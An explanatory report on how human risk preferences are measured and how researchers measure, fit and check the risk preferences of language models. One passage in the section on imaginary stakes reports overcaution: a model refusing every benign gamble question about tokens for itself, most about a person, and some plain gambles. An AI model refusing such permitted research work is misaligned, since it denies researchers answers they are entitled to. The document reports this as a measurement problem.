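# Human Risk Preferences and Large Language Models: Measurement, Adjustment and the Question of Whose Preferences Count

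## What risk preferences are and how they are measured in people

Someone with $10,000 to put away for a year might ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose between a savings account and a share fund. The account will add $400 for certain. The fund is equally likely to gain $2,000 or lose $1,000. The fund's average gain is $100 higher, but whether that makes up for an even chance of losing a tenth of the money depends on the person. Some careful people would choose the account and others the fund, and neither choice would be a mistake. These people differ in *risk preference*, which is how much expected gain a chooser will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. A program that recommends one of the two, or moves the money itself, also acts on a risk preference, whether or not anyone deliberately chose it.

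Economists and psychologists have measured people's risk preferences for decades, and researchers who test language models have largely adopted their gambles, questionnaires and formulas.

### Expected value, utility and the certainty equivalent

The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. A person's *certainty equivalent* for a gamble is the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble. In this example, a *risk-neutral* person's certainty equivalent is $50, a *risk-averse* person's is lower, and a *risk-seeking* person's is higher. Someone whose certainty equivalent is $40 would give up $10 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

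Economists usually explain these differences with *expected utility* theory. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and the gamble's value is the average of those utilities, weighted by probability. If each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, the chooser is risk-averse, because gaining $50 on top of $50 adds less utility than losing the first $50 takes away.

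Two utility functions turn up throughout the literature, since each sums up a chooser in a single number. One has *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or ln x when r = 1

A coefficient r of zero means risk neutrality, a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means risk seeking. If r = 0.5, for example, the utility of x dollars is 2√x. Winning $100 then has a utility of 20 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 10, the average of the two. A sure $25 also has a utility of 10, so a person with this r values the gamble at $25, half its expected value.

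The other function has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), where a positive a means risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−ax)

CRRA and CARA make different predictions when the stakes change. Under CRRA, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten, so the chooser with r = 0.5 values an even chance of $1,000 at $250. Under CARA, multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as making the chooser ten times as risk-averse. A CARA chooser who also values the $100 gamble at $25 (a is then about 0.024) values the even chance of $1,000 at only about $28, and hardly anyone would value it that low. A coefficient estimated from small gambles is therefore of little use for predicting choices about large ones until researchers decide which formula to trust.

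### Prospect theory

Expected utility describes real choices poorly in several respects, and *prospect theory* is the best-known repair. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as an account of how people do choose, not of how they ought to. The usual modern form comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, typically the chooser's present position, and decision weights take the place of probabilities. The value function is

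v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

where an α below 1 means that each further dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the last, and λ, the coefficient of *loss aversion*, is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If a gamble pays either one prize or nothing, the weight on the prize is w(p), where p is the chance of winning it. If there are several prizes, the weight on each one is w applied to the chance of winning that prize or a better one, minus w applied to the chance of winning a better one.

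Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25; γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People with a γ of 0.61 give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to nearly certain ones. A probability of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.13, a probability of 0.5 about 0.42 and a probability of 0.95 about 0.79.

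For an even chance of $100, these functions give the prize a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and a weight of 0.42. Multiplying the two gives 24.2, which is the value of a sure amount of about $37. This is close to the students' median certainty equivalent of $36 for this gamble.

Prospect theory's more distinctive prediction is a fourfold pattern. The students valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at $78, well below its expected value of $95, but they valued a 5% chance of the same prize at $14, nearly three times its expected value. The pattern reversed for losses. They considered a 95% chance of losing $100 only as bad as a sure loss of $84, so they would rather gamble than pay the expected $95. But they would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, which is an expected loss of $5. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. "Risk-averse" is therefore an incomplete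 description of most people, because the same person can avoid or seek risk depending on the odds and on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. Loss aversion appears in gambles that combine the two. The median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

One gamble is not enough to distinguish the theories. A CRRA chooser with r at about 0.3 also values the even chance of $100 at $37, without distorting probabilities. For a 5% chance of $100, however, the CRRA formula gives about $1.40 and the prospect-theory formula about $10, which is closer to the students' $14.

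Many later studies treat numbers from a small sample of twenty-five students as the human standard, but those numbers have held up reasonably well on average. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues) pooled 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters from 166 papers, and the average pattern again fits the theory. However, these are averages over experiments that rely heavily on students, so they are weaker evidence about the general population and weaker still about any one person.

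### Four standard tasks

An *elicitation task* is a standard set of choices or questions that researchers use to infer risk preferences. Studies of language models repeatedly use four of these tasks.

The most widely used method is the price list from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safe option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of the higher payoff is the same for both options, and rises from one tenth in the first row to certainty in the tenth. A has the higher expected value in the first four rows and B in the rest, so a risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B. The later the switch, the more risk-averse the person, and the number of safe choices gives a range for the person's CRRA coefficient, r. Someone with r = 0.5, who values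 an even chance of $100 at $25, makes six safe choices.

Holt and Laury gave the list to students and business-school faculty at three American universities, with the payoffs above and again with payoffs twenty times as large. Some choices were for real money and others were hypothetical. The percentages below are rounded, and some rows combine categories.

| Safe choices | CRRA coefficient r | Low stakes, real | 20 times, hypothetical | 20 times, real |
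|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 to 10 | above 0.97 | 4% | 6% | 17% |

Even with less than $4 at stake, about two thirds of people were risk-averse. With real money, the average number of safe choices rose from a little over five to six when the stakes were twenty times higher, and to 7.2 when they were ninety times higher, though only 18 people faced the highest stakes. Neither CRRA nor CARA utility fits this increase. CRRA predicts no change, and a CARA coefficient that fits the low stakes predicts nine safe choices at twenty times the payoffs. Holt and Laury needed a hybrid of the two functions to fit the whole range.

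Raising the stakes made almost no difference to people's choices when the money was imaginary. Of 93 people who made choices at twenty times the baseline payoffs for both real and imaginary money, 44 were more risk-averse with real money and only 7 were less so. This conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's experience that paying by results changed little, which was why they paid their students a flat fee. The disagreement matters for language models because they have no money to win or lose. The closest human comparison is with people who answered hypothetically, and those people understate how cautious they become when a large sum of real money is at stake.

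The list has other weaknesses. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, found that deleting some of the rows lowers measured risk aversion, even though the remaining rows are unchanged. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) argued that the list probably measures how people weight probabilities more accurately than it measures the curvature of their utility for money. This is a problem when the result is reported as a CRRA coefficient, which is meant to describe that curvature. The list also confuses some people. In the original experiment, 28 of 212 participants went back to A after switching to B, and Charness and Viceisza, in *Comprehension and Risk Elicitation in the Field*, found that participants in rural Senegal understood the list poorly.

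Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced an easier task in 1997, in which participants make a single investment. Each participant receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to stake. In a common version, the stake has an equal chance of being multiplied by 2.5 or lost, and the participant keeps the rest. Each staked dollar returns $1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person stakes everything. Most people hold something back, and group averages commonly lie between about half and two thirds of the money. A person with a CRRA coefficient of 0.3 would stake just over half, and someone with a coefficient of 0.5 would stake a third. The task is quick to explain, but it cannot distinguish risk-neutral people from risk-seeking ones, since both stake everything.

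In Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman's task, people choose one option from a short menu of even-chance gambles. One version offers $28 for certain, or an even chance of $24 or $36, $20 or $44, $16 or $52, $12 or $60, or $2 or $70. The average payoff rises by $2 with each option until it reaches $36 at the fifth. The sixth has the same average but a wider spread, so only someone who likes risk has a reason to prefer it. Choices tend to spread over the whole menu, with many in the middle. The task is simple, but the measure is coarse because a single choice places a person in one of only six categories.

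The last method uses survey questions instead of gambles. *Measuring Risk Attitudes in the Field*, an Oxford guide that ranks the methods by complexity, lists it as the simplest. In the best-known question, people rate whether they are generally willing to take risks or try to avoid them, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Answers cluster around the middle. No formula converts a "6" into a certainty equivalent, and two people may use the scale differently, but the question also covers risks that don't involve money.

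### How weakly one person's results agree

Most people look cautious in some of these tasks but not in others, which suggests that the tasks do not all measure the same trait. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people six behavioural tasks, all with real money. In one, where participants pump up a simulated balloon that earns more with each pump until it bursts, every participant was risk-averse. In a card game, 79% of the same people were risk-seeking. Only 13% had the same classification in all six tasks, little more than if the results had been shuffled among the participants.

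People's rankings also agreed only weakly across tasks, although a task can rank people correctly even when it misjudges their overall level of risk taking. The correlations between pairs of tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Fitting prospect theory to the choices did not make the results more consistent. Median loss aversion was 1.64 in one set of lotteries, 1.36 in another and 0.43 in the card game, which would mean that the same people weigh losses more heavily than gains in the lotteries but less heavily in the card game.

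The largest survey of the evidence, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comes to a similar result. It collected 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Questions about willingness to take risks correlated most strongly with one another, at 0.41. The correlation between behavioural tasks was 0.20, and between a task and a survey question it was around 0.1 or lower. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing.

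A single behavioural task is a noisy measure of risk preferences, even when the same people repeat it. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the reliability of behavioural tasks, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, carefully monitored students answered the same gambles in two sessions, and their answers correlated at 0.55.

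How much of the disagreement between measures comes from noise is debatable. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agree, and Pedroni and colleagues found a similar pattern after correcting for measurement error. But if two tasks each have a reliability of 0.25 and their errors are independent, their correlation cannot exceed 0.25, even if the underlying traits are identical. The observed correlation of 0.20 between tasks is close to that limit. Between a task and a survey question, the limit is about 0.39, far above the observed 0.1. By this rough estimate, noise could explain much of the disagreement among gambling tasks, but much less of the gap between what people choose in gambles and what they report about themselves.

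There is also evidence that different measures of risk preference share a common trait. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) combined 39 measures and extracted a general factor of risk preference, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from many different tests. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, that factor accounted for 61% of the variance the statistical model explained, and it was stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85 in the 109 people who came back. The same model needed a separate factor just for choices among lotteries. So a person may well have a general willingness to take risks, but a ten-row price list is a poor way to measure it. Such measures also don't reliably predict what people do outside the laboratory. *Risk Preferences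 and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) lists some studies that link them to health, schooling and financial success, and others that find weak links or none.

This limits what a comparison between people and a model can show. If a model makes as many safe choices as the average person on the Holt-Laury list, that result doesn't show how it would compare with people in the investment task or on the survey question. A model that looks cautious in one task and bold in another is not especially unlike people. Any human benchmark has to come from the same task the model was given, preferably with the same wording and kind of stakes.

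### A few terms for language models

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. *Temperature* is a setting that divides the logits before the conversion. If a model must answer A or B and the logit for A is higher by 1, it answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%. Holt and Laury included a similar noise parameter in their account of people, but they had to estimate it from the choices, whereas the operator of a model can often set it. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* then trains it to be a helpful and harmless assistant, and almost everyone who uses a chatbot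 uses a post-trained model. A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a described person would, such as a retired teacher of 68 with modest savings.

### What "human-like" can mean

A researcher who calls a model's risk preference "human-like" could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

The least demanding target is to match the average person, who makes about five safe choices on the Holt-Laury list at low stakes. Averages differ between countries and, in some tasks, between men and women, so even this target varies.

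A model can match the average risk preference without reproducing the variation across people. A model that makes five safe choices every time behaves like about a quarter of the participants in the table above, but not like the 8% who sought risk or the 17% who made seven or more safe choices. Raising the temperature would vary its answers, but only at random around one preference, whereas some of the variation among people comes from lasting differences between them.

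An adviser to a particular client needs to match that person's preferences. Matching the population's average and spread is not much use here, because a model could reproduce the whole distribution perfectly and still assign the wrong preference to each person. People's inconsistency also limits how well a model can predict their answers. If people's answers correlate at 0.55 with their own answers a few days later, a model's predictions of a single answer cannot be expected to do much better.

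Finally, a model might arrive at its choices by the same process as people, though matching choices are weak evidence of this. A model could value the even chance of $100 at $37 because it discounts larger sums, because it underweights a probability of one half, or because its training text included a discussion of this experiment. The difference matters when someone relies on the model for a gamble that nobody has tested, since the two formulas that agree on $37 differ by a factor of seven on the 5% chance.

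## Measuring the risk preferences of a language model

Suppose a language model has to choose between two portfolios for the coming year. Portfolio A has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 9% with a standard deviation of 25%. The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average, so B is much riskier, though it earns more on average. The choice therefore depends on the model's risk preference. But a single answer reveals little about that preference, because it may also depend on which portfolio is listed first, how the question is worded, or chance.

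To get a usable measurement, researchers turn a task into a prompt, restrict the model's answer, and either collect many answers or read the logits. They then correct for the order of the options, fit a utility function and check how well it fits. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) followed all these steps with twelve models in June 2026, using pairs of portfolios like the one above.

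### Turning a task into a prompt

Buchanan and Foster tell the model that it has two options for its annual financial portfolio, give the expected return and standard deviation of each, and ask it to answer only A or B. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the natural next token is a letter. The portfolios come from a grid of 170 combinations, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They ask each question in a new session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

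A researcher using a price list like Holt and Laury's must also decide whether to show all the rows at once or ask about each one separately. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, using a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances and a sure alternative of between 5 and 15 tokens. These tokens are an imaginary game currency, not pieces of text. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the two versions gave certainty equivalents 1.46 tokens apart, a large difference for a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens.

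Who receives the payoff also matters. Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, went from 9.6 to 7.8, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.5. Buchanan and Foster's prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio", so a model could take the question to be about its own preference or the user's.

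The next step is to restrict the model's answer, because otherwise it may avoid the choice, sometimes for good reasons. When Mikaelson and colleagues made Opus 5 pick one of two funds for a teachers' pension scheme, it picked one but added that a blend of the two would probably be better. A forced choice makes answers easy to count, but it rules out diversification, which a competent adviser might recommend. Models also don't always keep to the permitted answers. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, assigned about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B.

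Models that reason before answering need a looser format. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses one prompt that allows only "A" or "B" and another that allows reasoning of any length, provided the response ends with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". The researchers then extract the letter.

### Sampling answers or reading logits

Most of the strongest models run on their developers' servers and return only text, so researchers estimate choice probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Buchanan and Foster asked each portfolio question 20 times, and Mikaelson and colleagues asked about each sure amount 50 times. If a model is close to indifferent between two options, the estimated probability that it chooses one of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 answers and about 7 with 50.

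Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't need this repetition. The researcher runs the model once and reads the logits for A and B. If u_i is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability that the model produces token i is

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Programmers call this formula *softmax*. Economists have long used the same formula, under the name *conditional logit*, to explain choices by people. In Daniel McFadden's 1972 version, a person gives each option the value

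U_i = u_i + τε_i

and takes the option with the highest value. Here u_i is the option's stable utility and ε_i is random noise from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule produces exactly the softmax probabilities. With only two options, the proof is short. A wins if ε_B − ε_A is smaller than (u_A − u_B)/τ, and the difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so

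P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / τ))

An economist who studies people cannot see u_i, so she has to infer it from their choices and make an assumption about the noise. With an open-weight model, she can read u_i directly, and she knows the exact distribution of the noise because the sampling program generates it. The gap between two logits can then measure both which option the model favours and how strongly.

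The equivalence doesn't prove that a model has preferences in any richer sense, because it holds for every token that a model generates, including the next word of a recipe. It would also hold for a model that answered "A" to every question. Such a model would have a high "utility" for the letter A but no risk preference. The formula also describes one prompt at a time, so it doesn't require the scores for the same two portfolios to agree across prompts. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this and test separately whether the logits depend consistently on the portfolios.

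Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes in four areas, including religion and public policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, because preferred outcomes did not work as incentives.

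Another practical weakness of reading logits is that the most likely first token may not match the answer the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches in post-trained models, and warned that the method is especially unreliable for sensitive questions that a model is likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that models generally scored better on a standard knowledge test when researchers marked the written answer instead of the first-token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster reduce the mismatch by starting the model's reply with "I choose Option", but this also produces a measurement for a model that would otherwise have declined to choose.

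### Correcting for the order of the options

Some models favour whichever option comes first. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so its answers contained no information about the options themselves. Other models favour options labelled with particular letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concluded that the bias comes mainly from a higher starting probability for those letters, and only partly from position. It corrects the bias by estimating and removing that starting probability, which requires access to the model's probabilities. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether letter or position matters more, and permuting the options is the only workable remedy for models that return just text.

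Buchanan and Foster present every pair of portfolios twice and swap the labels the second time. Let Δu be the logit for A minus the logit for B in the original version, and Δu_mirror the same difference in the swapped version. The corrected gap is

Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu_mirror)

A constant bonus for the first option has the same sign in both versions, so it cancels, while a preference for one of the portfolios changes sign and remains. The option labelled A always comes first, so the correction works whether the letter or the position causes the bias.

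If a study only counts answers, averaging over both orders can hide position bias. A model that always picks the first option will choose each portfolio half the time, which looks like indifference. It is better to report how often swapping the order changes the choice, as Buchanan and Foster did for seven open-weight models. When one portfolio was plainly better, position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons. When higher return came with higher risk, the models picked the same slot in both versions 14% of the time, and this rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Position therefore matters most in close choices, which are the most useful for measuring a risk preference.

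### Fitting a utility function

Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's risk preference in one number, β. The value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. The formula comes from the utility function u(x) = x − βx², because the average of x² is σ² + μ². A positive β means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return counts, and a negative β means risk seeking.

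For portfolio A, σ² + μ² is 100 + 36 = 136, so its value is 6 − 136β. For portfolio B it is 625 + 81 = 706, so its value is 9 − 706β. The two values are equal when 570β = 3, or β ≈ 0.0053. A chooser with a lower β prefers B, and one with a higher β prefers A. Buchanan and Foster estimate β at about 0.003 for Qwen 3 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and about 0.007 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so Qwen leans towards B and GPT-4o towards A.

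The estimates come from a regression of the corrected logit gap on the differences between the two portfolios:

Δz = κΔμ − κβΔ(σ² + μ²)

The scale κ is how many logits the model adds for each extra unit of value, and β is the second coefficient divided by the first, with the sign reversed. For models that return only text, Buchanan and Foster choose the κ and β that make the observed answers most likely.

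Predicting a model's answer requires both β and κ. At a temperature of 1, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 14B would choose B about 67% of the time and that GPT-4o would choose A about 59% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B is more risk-averse than GPT-4o, with a β of 0.009, but its κ is so small that it would choose A only about 52% of the time. A user would hardly notice this preference from a few answers at that temperature, but at a temperature near zero the model would choose A every time.

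Option order can easily outweigh a preference of this size. Qwen 3 14B gave the first option an average bonus of 1.38 logits, while the preference for B is about 0.71 logits. With that average bonus, the model would choose A about 66% of the time if A came first, and B about 89% of the time if B came first.

The table gives the estimates for all twelve models, together with three of the consistency scores discussed below. A score of 1 means perfect consistency.

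| Model | β | κ | Identical options | Transitivity | Added third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
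| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |

All twelve models are risk-averse on this measure, and the highest β is almost four times the lowest. In the example, seven would lean towards B and four towards A, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet is too close to the dividing line to classify.

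β is not the CRRA coefficient r from the previous section, and it should not be compared with estimates of r from Holt and Laury's list. The quadratic formula also behaves strangely for large returns. With a β of 0.0114, utility peaks at a return of 44% and then falls, which would mean that Ministral preferred earning 44% to earning 60%. It is better to treat the formula as a summary of choices within the grid of portfolios than as a theory of what the model wants.

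*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many utility functions to a model's choices, including CRRA, CARA and prospect theory, and plots the fitted curve to show the model's risk preference. Mikaelson and colleagues fit none, because they think the evidence does not support a single stable utility function for language models. They plot how often the model chooses a sure amount over a gamble as the sure amount rises, fit a smooth curve, and report the certainty equivalent, which is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. This measure requires fewer assumptions than β, but it describes only that gamble.

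### Checking the fit

A regression produces a β even for a model whose choices make no sense. Buchanan and Foster therefore ran six checks, based on standard axioms of choice theory:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on offer. It was above 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.758.
- Monotonicity means that a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to be the model's choice. Every model scored 1.000.
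- Continuity means that if a portfolio improves gradually, from clearly worse than another to clearly better, the model passes through indifference on the way. Every model scored 1.000 here too.
- Transitivity means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Scores ran from 0.857 to 1.000.
- Reflexivity means that two identical portfolios get equal probabilities. Most models failed badly.
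- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, leaves the odds between those two unchanged. Scores ran from 0.122 to 0.920.

The models respond sensibly to the numbers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, with about one in seven of the sequences tested ending in a cycle. This could cost the model's principal (the person or body it chooses for) money, because a trader could lead the model around the cycle and charge a little at each step.

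A reflexivity score of 0.001 means that one label gets more than 99.9% of the probability even though the portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster consider this economically harmless because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way, but their figures of 14% and 42% show that position also decides choices between different portfolios. The bias can also go unnoticed. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* found little or no order bias in GPT-4o, yet the model scored 0.009 on the reflexivity test, where the options differed only in label and position.

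The effect of a third option is harder to interpret because the score depends on κ. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of roughly 15, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of only about 17%, but Llama's logits barely respond to anything. Among the seven open-weight models, the ranking by κ is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking on this check. A rough calculation that divides the shift in logits by κ suggests that Llama is the less consistent of the two, since the extra option moves its comparison of the other two options by about four percentage points of return and Gemma's by about two.

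How well the formula fits also depends on which pairs of portfolios the model is asked to compare. Buchanan and Foster selected pairs that would make β as precise as possible, and for the open-weight models their formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps. With randomly chosen pairs, it explained 48% to 71%. The estimates of β changed by at most about an eighth, which suggests that β is a fair average description even though the formula misses a good deal about individual choices. To test the estimator further, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two known values of β and recovered both almost exactly.

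Changes in wording affected the results much more. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format with fewer words, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which would switch its choice in the example from A to B. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091, one of the most risk-averse results, to 0.0002, which is nearly risk neutral, and a third wording gave 0.0058. Gemma 4 varied far less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions. Ministral's reported standard error is only 0.0003 because it reflects uncertainty under one wording, not variation between wordings. For some of these models, rewording the prompt changes β by more than most pairs of models differ, so a ranking based on one prompt is not reliable.

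### Imaginary stakes and refusals

Language models never receive the money they choose between, so researchers cannot repeat Holt and Laury's comparison of real and imaginary stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues instead described consequences for the tokens in their game. They told the models that more tokens would mean more computing hardware for themselves or another AI system, stronger steering of future answers towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person at $10 per token. Eight of nine models responded, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards the sure amount. Because these consequences were only sentences in a prompt, the experiment shows sensitivity to described stakes but not how models would respond to real ones.

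In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to real stakes by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models chose between tasks, not gambles, but a similar design could test risk preferences if the outcome of a gamble determined how much tedious work the model then had to do.

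Refusals create a different problem, because the answers that remain may not be typical. Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person. In a question about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. It also refused some gambles with no story attached up to a third of the time. The researchers suspect that a safety filter was reacting to the wording, but the filter's refusals come with no explanation. Opus 5, its predecessor, refused none of 17,750 questions from the same set. A certainty equivalent based only on the questions that Opus 5.5 answered would partly reflect which questions were refused.

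### Newer models and models that reason first

Buchanan and Foster chose models that could answer in a single token without reasoning first. This keeps the mathematics exact, but it excludes the strongest current models. Several models in their sample, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Developers of the leading hosted models generally don't reveal the full set of logits, and users can't switch reasoning off in some of those models. Researchers therefore have to measure them from repeated answers.

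Asking a model to reason before it chooses can change its measured risk preference considerably. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking first, Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, just enough to switch its choice from A to B in the example, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0065. For Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B, β rose. With explanations, the order bias grew in three of the four models and changed direction in Qwen, where it also became larger.

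*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Among 20 models, those built for reasoning were insensitive to the order of the gambles and to whether the prompt described gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. The two results are compatible if training affects this sensitivity more than reasoning aloud does. Buchanan and Foster prompted models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to reason aloud, whereas Ge and colleagues compared models with different training and identify training for mathematical reasoning as a key factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. Choices often barely responded to differences in expected value with reasoning off, but with it on, the models switched sharply to whichever option had the higher expected value and valued gains almost in proportion to their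 size.

The newest models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study show the same tendency. On the gamble for 20 tokens, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result is effectively risk-neutral, because a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10 gets a fitted value of about 9.5. Built-in reasoning was off for this comparison, so it cannot fully explain the change.

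With reasoning at its default setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 gave nearly the same answers however the researchers posed the question. They tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, among other changes, and the certainty equivalents moved by less than 0.2 tokens. For the rewordings and added sentences, though, that figure leaves out the fifth of results that varied most. Opus 5 moved by between 0.4 and 1.5 tokens, depending on what changed. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.)

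Consistent answers about 20 tokens poorly predict answers about larger sums. Another test used gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times their expected value, which rose in steps from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but it valued the largest gamble, which paid $5 million or $15 million, at about $9.2 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued that gamble at about $8.5 million and Claude Sonnet 5 at about $7.6 million, and all three were less cautious at low stakes. A CRRA coefficient estimated from the small gambles would therefore have underestimated how cautious these models become at high stakes.

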